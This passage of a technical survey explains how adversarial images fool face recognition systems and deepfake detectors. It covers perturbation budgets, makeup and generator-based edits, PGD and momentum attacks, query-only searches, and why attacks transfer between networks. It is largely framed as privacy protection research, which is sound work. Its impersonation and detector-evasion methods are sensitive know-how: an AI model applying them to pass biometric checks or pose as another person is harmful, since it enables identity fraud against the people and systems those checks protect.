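| Clip2Protect | makeup | about 28 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

DiffAM's makeup changes the pixels about four times as much as TIP-IM's noise, but DiffAM has the better (lower) LPIPS score. FaceCloak has the best LPIPS score of the five and the second-worst SSIM. A method's rank for image quality therefore depends heavily on which measure its designers report.

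### Where to spend the budget

A uniform budget sets the same limit on changes to a person's eyes as on changes to the wall behind them. Changing the background has very little effect. *Phantom* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against face-swapping, gave 0.0% protection when it altered only the area outside the face.

Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the opposite choice. They used a bell-shaped budget map centred on the face, scaled to keep the average at 16/255, with a peak of 32/255. Dodging success rose from 60.1% with a uniform budget to 92.9%. MI-FGSM reached only slightly more, 96.3%, with 32/255 everywhere, so the extra budget away from the face would have added little.

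SSM-Attack, which the same researchers published in October 2026, sets a separate limit εᵢ on the change to each pixel. A state-space network, which reads the image as a sequence and keeps a running summary of it, predicts these limits. A gradient search then looks for a perturbation with |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ. On 300 photographs, SSM-Attack dodged recognition 93.7% of the time, against 89.7% for a variant with the same limit for every pixel and 55.7% for MI-FGSM at 16/255. Most of its lead over MI-FGSM therefore comes from something other than the per-pixel limits. The per-pixel limits helped more when the front end aligned and cropped the face, where SSM-Attack succeeded 82.5% of the time and the uniform variant 72.5%.

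The budget may not have to be learned. In their main test of 1,000 photographs, Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a rate of 92.9% for SSM-Attack, the same as for the hand-drawn map on a smaller sample. Any advantage the network has over a simple map must therefore be in how the pictures look. SSM-Attack's images look much closer to the originals than MI-FGSM's (LPIPS of 0.112 against 0.318), but MI-FGSM spreads its noise over the whole frame, so this comparison doesn't show whether learning the map helps.

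### Makeup and edits made by a generator

Makeup allows large changes that look deliberate. Adv-Makeup (2021) painted eye shadow onto the face, and AMT-GAN (2022) copied a whole makeup style from a reference photograph. Clip2Protect (2023) took the style from a written description. DiffAM (2024) used a diffusion model to remove makeup and to apply it in a form that fools recognisers. All four methods adjust the makeup until the embedding moves as intended. Yahn and colleagues object that the result is often highly visible and may not suit people who don't wear makeup.

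Other methods edit the face through an image generator's latent space. An encoder compresses the photograph into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into a picture. Small changes to the latent tend to alter features such as skin tone, expression or eye shape without adding speckle. Because the decoder is differentiable, gradients can flow from the recogniser back through the picture to the latent, or to the generator's weights.

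The second route is the one taken by Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, a July follow-up to their Adv-TGD. The attack encodes the source photograph with Stable Diffusion, adds a fixed amount of noise to the latent, lets the generator remove it, and decodes the result. Three surrogates compare the picture with the target person. The gradient then changes only a small set of added weights called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W in the generator's attention layers, LoRA substitutes

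W + (α/r) BA

where W stays frozen, B has r columns and A has r rows. DiffAttack uses r = 16 and α = 64. If W were 1,024 × 1,024, the attack would adjust 32,768 numbers in place of about a million. It makes 45 adjustments for each pair of source and target faces.

The loss has the same three identity terms as Adv-TGD (the hinge, the directional term and source suppression) but no term for visible difference. Ahmadieh and Karimian include a norm bound when they state the problem, but no step of the procedure they describe enforces it. The picture stays near the original only because the process starts from the original's latent, the generator tends to produce natural faces, and the adjustments are few and small.

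DiffAttack succeeded at impersonation 84.86% of the time on average across two datasets and four recognisers, at a FAR of 1%, but only 62.63% of the time on FaceNet. Of the six methods compared, it had the best SSIM, at 0.961, but ranked fifth on both PSNR, at 24.54 decibels, and FID, which measures how closely a whole set of images resembles real photographs. That PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 15 steps per pixel, nearly as much as a 16/255 budget would allow if every pixel used all of it. The high SSIM suggests that much of the change is smooth, such as a shift in tone.

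Flux-Guard does have a visibility penalty. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Flux-Guard*, it combines protection with an edit that the user asks for, such as lipstick or glasses. The generator makes the edit in the first 20 of its 25 steps. In the last five, the attack changes the latent itself, with ten updates per step, to minimise

ω L_id + λ L_perc

L_id is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the target, averaged over three surrogates. L_perc is the squared difference between the VGG features of the attacked picture and those of the same edit without the attack, where VGG is an older image-classification network. Both pictures include the lipstick, so the penalty doesn't count it. Raising λ made the pictures look better and the attack succeed less often, as the simple model predicts.

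The identity weight ω also adapts to each picture. It falls along a steep S-shaped curve, from about 0.98 when L_perc is 0.1 to 0.53 at 0.3 and 0.07 at 0.5, so the attack weakens once the damage becomes noticeable. Without this adjustment, success on FaceNet fell from 62.9% to 46.5%. Overall, Flux-Guard impersonated its targets 86.5% of the time on CelebA-HQ and 75.6% on LADN, a makeup dataset. FaceNet was again the hardest network to fool, with success rates of 62.9% and 49.3%.

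### One photograph or all of them

Most of these methods start again for every picture. The alternative is to compute one perturbation for a person and add it to all their photographs, which takes almost no time once the mask exists. The loss becomes an average over n photographs x₁, …, xₙ of the person:

L(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L_id(xᵢ + δ)

The mask has to work across poses, expressions and lighting, so it can't exploit the details of any one picture. *OPOM* (2022), short for "one person, one mask", pioneered the approach for faces, but making a mask requires many photographs of the user. Reusing the mask is also a security risk, because anyone who gets hold of one photograph both with and without it can subtract one version from the other and remove most of the mask from the user's other photographs.

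FaceCloak, which Yahn and colleagues published in May 2026, needs only one photograph. It passes the photograph's ArcFace embedding to a face generator, which produces eight synthetic pictures of the person with different poses, expressions and lighting. It then takes ten gradient steps to find a single mask for all eight. The loss pulls the embeddings towards the gallery face farthest from the user and pushes them away from the nearest one.

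The basic budget is 8/255. FaceCloak raises it to 32/255 in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and at finely textured pixels, where noise is harder to see. It also learns a map that strengthens or weakens the mask at each pixel.

Yahn and colleagues tested the masks on six recognisers and two sets of 500 people. Each search gallery held the person's other photographs and at least 10,000 pictures of strangers. Protection succeeded if a stranger ranked first. With ArcFace as the surrogate, the rates were:

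| Recogniser | Privacy-Commons | Privacy-Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 90.0% | 82.2% |
| CosFace | 77.2% | 72.7% |
| SFace | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| MobileNet | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| SENet | 85.9% | 79.5% |
| IR50 | 96.9% | 85.1% |

The ablation shows where the protection comes from. On Privacy-Commons, averaged over the networks, the plain mask protected 76.6% of the time. The larger budget around the eyes, nose and mouth raised this to 85.8%, the learned map to 86.6%, and the texture rule to 86.8%. Almost all of the gain came from letting the most telling parts of the face change four times as much. AdvCloak, the strongest earlier method, averaged about 79% in the same test, so FaceCloak's lead depends on that larger allowance. (On Privacy-Celebrities, the ablation gives 87.5% for the full method, but the main results average only 81.0%.)

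The plain mask's 76.6% is also far above MI-FGSM's 3.2% with the same 8/255 budget. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Yahn and colleagues compared each picture with other photographs of the person and applied no threshold, whereas an MI-FGSM image succeeded only if it no longer matched its own original.

Preserving image quality reduces protection less than one might expect. When Yahn and colleagues computed masks on MobileNet and kept SSIM at 0.95, the masks still protected close to 70% of the time on the other five networks. Raising the budget from the smallest to the largest they tried increased average protection from 67.0% to 85.6%, but protection on MobileNet rose only from 71.8% to 73.6%.

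### When a natural-looking edit changes the person

"Imperceptible" usually means that the change is within some bound. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, a 2021 workshop paper, argued that people can still notice such attacks, especially those strong enough to work in the black-box setting. Generators raise a different problem, because an edit can look natural and still change who the person appears to be. If it narrows the jaw a little, moves the eyes closer together and adds ten years, the picture may be sharp and free of artefacts, and nobody who sees it without the original will suspect anything, but the subject's friends may think it shows someone else.

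BoundStyle, the attack in *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), finds the latent **l** from which the generator StyleGAN3 reproduces a photograph. It then looks for a nearby latent **l** + δ whose image the recogniser no longer matches to another photograph of the same person. The bound ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β limits distance in the latent space but does not cap the change to any pixel. β must be large enough for the attack to fool the recogniser and small enough that people still see the same person.

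The bound alone doesn't guarantee the second condition, because distance in the latent space doesn't measure likeness. If β is too large, the subject's friends may not recognise the person in the picture. A recogniser that rejects the match then gives the same answer they would, so it makes little sense to count the rejection as an error. A success rate for latent edits is therefore meaningful only at edit sizes where people still recognise the subject.

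Shapira and colleagues also found that the visible edit isn't always what fools the network. DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that edits faces with a diffusion model, succeeded much less often after its images were JPEG-compressed. Compression removes fine noise but leaves a change of expression or age intact, so the images evidently contained adversarial pixel noise as well as the natural-looking edit.

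The standard quality scores can miss a change of identity. SSIM averages over the whole picture, including the background. If a face filled 40% of the frame and nothing else changed, DiffAttack's score of 0.961 would correspond to about 0.90 on the face. Ahmadieh and Karimian ran no test with human viewers, though they describe their images as indistinguishable from genuine photographs. Even a photograph that looks genuine can look like the wrong person. It would be better to test whether people can match the altered picture with a different photograph of the subject.

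Whether losing the likeness counts as failure depends on the purpose. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, define their field as hiding identity from either a recogniser or a human observer, and ask for a photorealistic result. A convincing picture of a stranger meets that standard. It would work for passers-by in a published street scene but would be useless as a profile picture. Some impersonators don't need a likeness to any original. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, create synthetic faces that look clearly different from the target to a human viewer but that the recogniser matches to the target.

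## How gradient descent finds the perturbation

Once the maker of an image has chosen a loss and a limit on the change, finding δ is an optimisation problem. Gradient descent solves it much as it trains a network. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, while an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts one image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote both tasks as one nested problem for classifiers:

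min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the δ that raises the classifier's loss the most. The outer problem, adversarial training, is to find weights that keep this maximum loss low. Making an adversarial photograph involves only the inner problem. The dodging and impersonation losses for faces must be minimized, so the search subtracts the gradient where an attack on a classifier would add it.

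### From the loss back to the pixels

Each round of the search begins with a forward pass. The recogniser turns the 37,632 colour values of the crop into an embedding **a**, and the loss turns the embedding into a single number. Backpropagation then works in the opposite direction. It first finds how the loss changes with each of the 512 coordinates of **a**, which for a cosine loss is the turning direction derived earlier. The chain rule links those coordinates to each colour value xᵢ:

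gᵢ = ∂L/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂L/∂aₖ) (∂aₖ/∂xᵢ)

The factors ∂aₖ/∂xᵢ would fill a table of 512 × 37,632 entries, or about 19 million. Backpropagation avoids building this table by carrying the 512 slopes back through the network one layer at a time. It ends with the gradient **g**, which has one slope for each colour value. This takes about as much computation as two or three embeddings. If gᵢ is 0.002, raising that colour value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.00002.

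### The best single step

For a small δ, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

Each term of the sum involves only one colour value, so the terms can be minimised one by one. If |δᵢ| may not exceed ε, the lowest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is −ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches at δᵢ = −ε sign(gᵢ). The sign is +1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one. The best move for the whole image, and the fall in the loss that it should produce, are therefore

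δ = −ε sign(**g**), fall = ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for classifiers. The method moves every colour value by the full ε, however small its slope. Under a limit on the ℓ2 norm, the best step would follow the gradient itself, so values with steeper slopes would move further.

Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across all the colour values. With n colour values and slopes of average size m, the predicted fall in cosine similarity is εmn. For a budget ε of 8/255 and 37,632 values, an average slope of only 0.0004 gives a fall of 0.47. That would lower the similarity between two typical photographs of one person from the 0.47 estimated earlier to about zero.

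Random noise of the same size changes the loss far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the slopes are equal in size, the sign step changes the loss √n times as much as typical random noise of ±ε, or about 194 times for this crop. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a related effect in training, where a handwritten-digit classifier trained on images with random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, while one trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%.

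FGSM is exact when the score is linear. On a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. Deep networks are only approximately linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in piecewise linear networks, an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions. The path between them also crossed more regions than a path in a random direction, so the gradient computed at the original image becomes inaccurate sooner along the attack path than along a random one.

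### Repeating the step

The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the search runs as follows:

1. Set each entry of δ₀ to a random value between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient **g**ₜ of the loss at x + δₜ.
3. Take a step of size α: δ′ = δₜ − α sign(**g**ₜ).
4. Clip each entry of δ′ to the range from −ε to ε, and then clip the resulting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. This gives δₜ₊₁.
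5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken T steps.

Step 4, the projection, moves the image to the nearest allowed one. An earlier version of the search, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), started from the unaltered image and changed each value by one level (on the 0–255 scale) per step. Under its rule for the number of steps, a budget of 8 levels takes 10 steps and a budget of 16 takes 20.

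Suppose a two-pixel image, (0.8, 0.2), serves as its own embedding, the target direction is (0, 1), ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05. For simplicity, the search starts from the original image, where the gradient of the cosine is (−0.29, 1.14). The search therefore darkens the first pixel and brightens the second.

| Step | Image | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.24 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.32 |
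| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.39 |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35), clipped back to (0.70, 0.30) | 0.39 |

After two steps, both pixels have changed by the maximum of 0.1, and clipping undoes every further step. The linear formula predicts a gain of 0.1 × (0.29 + 1.14) = 0.14 from the starting point, close to the true gain of 0.15. Following the gradient itself, scaled so that the larger change is 0.1, would give (0.775, 0.30) and a similarity of only 0.36, because the first pixel would change by much less than the limit.

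A single FGSM step of 0.1 would also have reached (0.70, 0.30), because the gradient's signs never change in this example, whereas many of them change between steps in a real recogniser. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked four object classifiers using each network's own gradients. FGSM fooled them 55.3% to 72.9% of the time, and the repeated version 98.6% to 100%.

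### Adding momentum

Dong and colleagues' own method, MI-FGSM, bases each step on a running total of past gradients:

1. Set α = ε/T, δ₀ = 0 and **v**₀ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient **g**ₜ of the loss at x + δₜ.
3. Update the running total: **v**ₜ₊₁ = μ**v**ₜ + **g**ₜ / ‖**g**ₜ‖₁.
4. Take a step: δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − α sign(**v**ₜ₊₁), keeping pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken T steps.

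‖**g**ₜ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. Dividing by it stops a few steps with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count. At μ = 0 only the current gradient matters, and at μ = 1 all past gradients count equally.

For example, suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel over four steps are proportional to 3, −1, 3 and −1. Without momentum, the pixel moves down, up, down and up, and ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel moves down all four times.

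Momentum mainly helps attacks transfer to other networks. It made almost no difference on the network that supplied the gradients, where MI-FGSM succeeded 98.5% to 100% of the time. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran MI-FGSM for 50 steps in the budget tests described earlier.

### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The step size α and the number of steps T depend on each other. If α = ε/T, where ε is the budget, a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit only by moving the same way at every step, so it never needs clipping to the budget. Croft and colleagues used α = 1.5ε/T, which leaves room for some steps in the wrong direction. With a budget of 8 levels and 100 steps, each step was 0.12 levels. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out the drawback of tying α to T in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, which is that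 the maker has to fix the number of steps in advance.

A sign step of fixed size also cannot settle on the best value. If the best value for a pixel's change is 0 and the change is currently 0.02, a step of 0.05 takes it to −0.03, and the next step takes it back to 0.02. Tao and colleagues note that sign steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one. Their alternative, AdaMI, divides each entry of the running total by the square root of a running average of its squares. They prove that AdaMI converges on convex problems, but the proof doesn't cover a recogniser's loss, which is not convex. A small oscillation does little harm to someone who only needs to cross a threshold, especially if they keep the best image found so far.

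Without a fixed budget, taking more steps also makes the change larger. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) moved each value by 0.0025 per step and varied the number of steps on full-size photographs. A commercial service of the time ranked the right person first in 89.0% of searches with unaltered photographs, 63.0% after 10 steps, 34.0% after 20 and 11.0% after 50. The longer search and the larger change both contributed to this drop, and the test does not separate their effects.

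### When a penalty replaces the bound

Sign steps work well with a hard bound but less well with a penalty for visible difference, because they move every pixel by α even where the gradient is close to zero. The usual alternative is Adam, an optimiser also common in training. For each variable, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and scales each step by the first divided by the square root of the second. When the identity loss and the penalty push a pixel back and forth, the average gradient shrinks and so do the steps, which lets the pixel settle. LowKey nevertheless combines sign steps with an LPIPS penalty. Adam also suits edits made through a generator, where the variables are latents or weights and a limit on pixel values does not translate into a simple limit on them.

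*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compared Adam with plain gradient descent and momentum. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. The method still takes a lot of computation because it has to search for the right balance between the two terms. The paper put a weight c on the fooling term and looked for the smallest c that worked, using 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps each. That is 200,000 gradients for one image, compared with 50 or 100 for a typical PGD run.

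Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step interferes with momentum, because it moves the image without updating the running averages. The paper avoids this by writing each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies in the allowed range, and optimising w.

The finished image also has to be rounded to whole levels. Rounding hardly matters when a pixel has changed by 8 levels, but it can undo the very small changes that a penalty favours. The paper's method repaired such images by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

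### The flat start in dodging

When the reference is the photograph under attack, a dodging search starts at the flat spot described earlier, where the similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so in exact arithmetic the search would never change any pixels.

For the two-pixel image, the similarity is nearly flat around its maximum. With (0.8, 0.2) as its own reference, darkening the first pixel and brightening the second by 0.01 each lowers the similarity by only 0.0001. Changing each by 0.1, ten times as much, lowers it by 0.013, more than a hundred times as much.

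Croft and colleagues' version of MI-FGSM minimises this similarity, and its update rule has no random start. It still lowered the average similarity to −0.16 when the attack and the test used the same face detector. Rounding errors may explain how such a search leaves its starting point. Because of them, a computed gradient is rarely exactly zero, and the sign function turns even a slope of a billionth into a full step.

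A random start does the same thing deliberately. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) helps to explain why this works, using the same problem in classifiers. Near its maximum, the similarity is about 1 − ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how sharply it curves in each direction. After a small random displacement **d**, the downhill direction is H**d**. Multiplying by H strengthens the parts of **d** along which the similarity falls fastest, so even the first step favours useful directions. Repeating the multiplication brings the search closer to the best direction, but one multiplication was enough on several of the paper's benchmarks. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) applied the same method to voice embeddings.

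Blurring also gives the search a nonzero gradient at the start. Half of LowKey's loss compares the original photograph with a blurred copy of the altered one. The blur separates their embeddings before the search changes any pixels. Cherepanova and colleagues added the blur for other reasons, to make the perturbation smoother and help it survive filtering.

The third remedy is to use a different photograph of the subject as the reference. At a similarity of 0.47, the gradient of the cosine already has 88% of its maximum length. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes one-step and multi-step attacks by Zhong and Deng that work on pairs of different photographs of the same person.

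### What a failed search shows

A deep network's loss, as a function of the pixels, has many local minima, where no small change to the pixels lowers the loss. Gradient descent usually ends at or near one of them, but a lower point may exist elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

In practice, the solutions the gradient search finds tend to be about equally good. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, starting from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out much stronger isolated solutions. Still, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit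 from restarts, especially against networks trained to resist attack.

A successful search is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. An image that fools the recogniser proves that such an image exists, and anyone with the recogniser can check it. A search can fail just because it started at a poor point, took steps that were too large or stopped too soon. In the two-pixel example, though, a failed search would be conclusive. If the threshold were 0.40, the search would fail at 0.39, and no allowed image could do better, because darkening the first pixel and brightening the second always helps. No such simple rule exists for a deep network with 37,632 inputs.

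Gradients can also be misleading. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) studied classifiers that resist gradient attacks unusually well, and tested them with attacks including a version of PGD that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, likewise combines several gradient searches with one that uses no gradients.

### Searching without gradients

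A query-based search needs only the system's answers, not its weights. If the system returns a similarity score S, two queries give the slope in one direction **u**:

slope ≈ [S(x + σ**u**) − S(x − σ**u**)] / 2σ

*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) uses this estimate to reconstruct faces from similarity scores. Measuring the slope separately for each colour value would take 75,264 queries per step, while backpropagation finds them all in one pass. Query-based searches therefore usually work with fewer variables. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built a grey forehead patch by trying random blobs and keeping whichever lowered the similarity most. After about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, the patch evaded recognition 80.7% of the time on Labeled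 Faces in the Wild. Without regular restarts from a blank patch, the rate fell to 58.0%, so poor local minima are a problem for this search too. Some systems reveal only whether two faces match. For these, *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) starts from an image that already succeeds, such as the target person's own photograph, and moves it towards the original as long as the system still gives the desired answer.

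## Why an image that fools one network may fool another

Without the target network's gradients, the maker of an adversarial image usually computes it on a surrogate network and relies on transfer, which Kilany and Mahfouz define as a perturbed example's capacity to influence models other than those used to create it. White-box success, meaning success against the network that supplied the gradients, shows only that the search worked on that network.

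How often adversarial images transfer between two networks can depend heavily on which network they were computed on. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, trained the same ResNet-50 design on four face datasets and made impersonation images for 10,000 pairs of people, with a budget of 10 levels and a FAR of 0.1%. With a plain gradient attack, images computed on the network trained on VGGFace2 fooled the one trained on CASIA-WebFace 65.95% of the time, compared with 7.29% in the opposite direction. A good explanation of transfer has to cover both why it happens and why it can work much better in one direction than the other.

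### How far the gradients agree

Suppose the attack takes one small step of length ε, measured by the ℓ2 norm. Write **s** for the surrogate's gradient and **g** for the target network's. The step goes straight down the surrogate's slope, so δ = −ε**s**/‖**s**‖, and the target network's loss falls by about

ε (**s** · **g**) / ‖**s**‖ = ε ‖**g**‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access to the target network, the fall would be ε‖**g**‖. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result for classifiers and concluded that, for small changes, the cosine of the angle between the gradients is the share of the white-box effect that carries over.

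The share of a step's effect that carries over to another network can be small and still be far above chance. Two unrelated gradients with 37,632 entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.005, ignoring its sign. A cosine of 0.2 is about forty times larger, but it means that only a fifth of the effect carries over, so a step that lowers the similarity by 0.60 on the surrogate would lower it by 0.12 on the target network. For sign steps, the share depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign. If all slopes are equally steep and the signs agree for 60% of the colour values, the other 40% work against the attack, and the difference is again a fifth of the full effect.

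The formula also contains ‖**g**‖, the size of the target network's gradient, so networks with larger gradients are easier to fool from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies with the sample of data used to train it. If it varies a lot, the low point that the search finds may exist only on that surrogate. In their tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, attacks from better-aligned surrogates transferred better, and simpler, more strongly regularised models usually made better surrogates.

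This account treats the loss as linear, which is a poor approximation over a long search. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so alignment at the original photograph cannot explain 65.95% one way and 7.29% the other. The difference would have to come from the other two factors or from what happens later in the search. The formula also doesn't explain why networks trained separately by different people should have similar gradients.

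### Useful but fragile features

One explanation is that the networks learn the same features from their data, including features that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for every image. A useful feature that is not robust is called non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its relationship to the label.

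Ordinary training favors useful features, whether or not they are robust. Networks trained on similar data are therefore likely to learn many of the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses those features should mislead all of the networks.

Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until a standard network put it in a wrong class. They then labelled it as that class, so to a person the altered images look like mislabelled photographs. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels, where guessing would score 10%. The new networks scored 63.3% when the wrong classes were random. They scored 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, even though learning from the visible content of those images would have led to wrong answers. The perturbations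 must therefore have contained features that help to classify ordinary photographs.

The researchers also trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This is the pattern that shared features would produce, although five architectures is a small sample.

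Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on images containing them learns nothing useful. Such perturbations must exploit something peculiar to the one network. Ilyas and colleagues cite this work and accept that fragile features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples.

The line between fragile and robust features may also be less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that object classifiers were better surrogates after adversarial training, which discourages reliance on fragile features. This fits the 2021 paper's view, because these classifiers should have been worse surrogates than ordinary ones if transfer depended on fragile features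 alone.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network represents concepts. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions cannot give them all directions at right angles to each other, so a change along one concept's direction also affects others. In small artificial networks where the researchers could control this overlap, the overlap alone was enough to create adversarial examples. They present this explanation as an addition to those based on the data.

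Most of this evidence comes from object classifiers, but some results on faces agree with it. Zhong and Deng compared attacks on the embedding with attacks on the class scores that a recogniser computes during training. When images computed on a network trained on VGGFace2 were tested on one trained on WebFace, the embedding attack succeeded 65.95% of the time and the class-score attack 31.92%. The two training sets contain different people, so the class scores have little in common, while the embeddings describe faces in general. Transfer can also be almost complete. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) reports that images computed on ArcFace lost 0.98 to 0.99 of their cosine similarity to the originals on CosFace, SphereFace and ElasticFace. However, all four recognisers are similar because they use margin losses.

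### Shared architecture and shared training data

The same adversarial image tends to fool networks with similar architectures. *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of one design, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, even without adversarial training. But shared architecture cannot fully explain transfer, because *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that perturbations computed on neural networks also transfer to older systems built on hand-designed image features, which do not share that architecture. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that some apparent transfer can depend on two networks resizing the photograph on the same pixel grid.

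Which matters more, the architecture or the training data? Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC* (2021), tested this on five recognisers that each had to name one of 100 known people. The attacker knew the target network's training data, its architecture, both or neither, and built a surrogate accordingly. The attacks were PGD with a budget of 8/255 and several that changed a limited area without a budget, such as coloured stickers on the cheeks and forehead. These are some of the dodging success rates:

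| Target network and attack | Knows neither | Knows data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, sticker | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| FaceNet, PGD | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| VGGFace, PGD | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| ArcFace101, face mask | 26% | 36% | 54% | 99% |
| ArcFace50, PGD | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |

Tong and colleagues concluded that knowing the architecture is significantly more important than knowing the training data. Their set-up favours that conclusion in two ways. An attacker who supposedly did not know the training data still used other photographs of the same 100 people from the same collection. The researchers also started each network from published weights for its architecture, so a surrogate with the right architecture probably began from the same weights as the target. The exception in the last row probably arose because an attacker who did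 not know the architecture attacked the other four designs together, and for ArcFace50 those included the similar ArcFace18 and ArcFace101.

Zhong and Deng's results on recognisers give a less tidy picture. One of their networks, a ResNet-50 trained on WebFace with an ordinary classification loss, appears in three separate comparisons. In each, it faces three networks that differ from it in one respect only. These are the average impersonation rates with the plain attack:

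| What differs | Images from this network fool the others | Images from the others fool this network |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7.8% | 44.4% |
| Loss function | 18.3% | 15.1% |
| Architecture | 21.7% | 27.9% |

Changing the training data reduces transfer most when this network is the surrogate and least when it is the target. WebFace, with about half a million images, is the smallest of the four collections, so the data comparison may partly reflect the amount of data. A surrogate trained on a large and varied collection would be a better choice than one that merely resembles the target.

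The largest controlled comparison concerns a different task. In September 2026, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, studied networks that judge whether a face picture is genuine or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. That gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target network for each of two attacks. One was AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, averages its loss over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The researchers compared pairs that shared a given property with pairs that did not but were otherwise alike. Sharing the property raised the success rate by this many percentage points:

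| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Whether shared architecture or shared training data matters more depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same architecture respond similarly to small changes in a given image, while networks trained on the same data rely on similar fragile cues. An attack that has to survive random rotations and shifts may depend more on those cues. This explanation is still a conjecture because they did not measure gradients or features. They also trained each detector only once.

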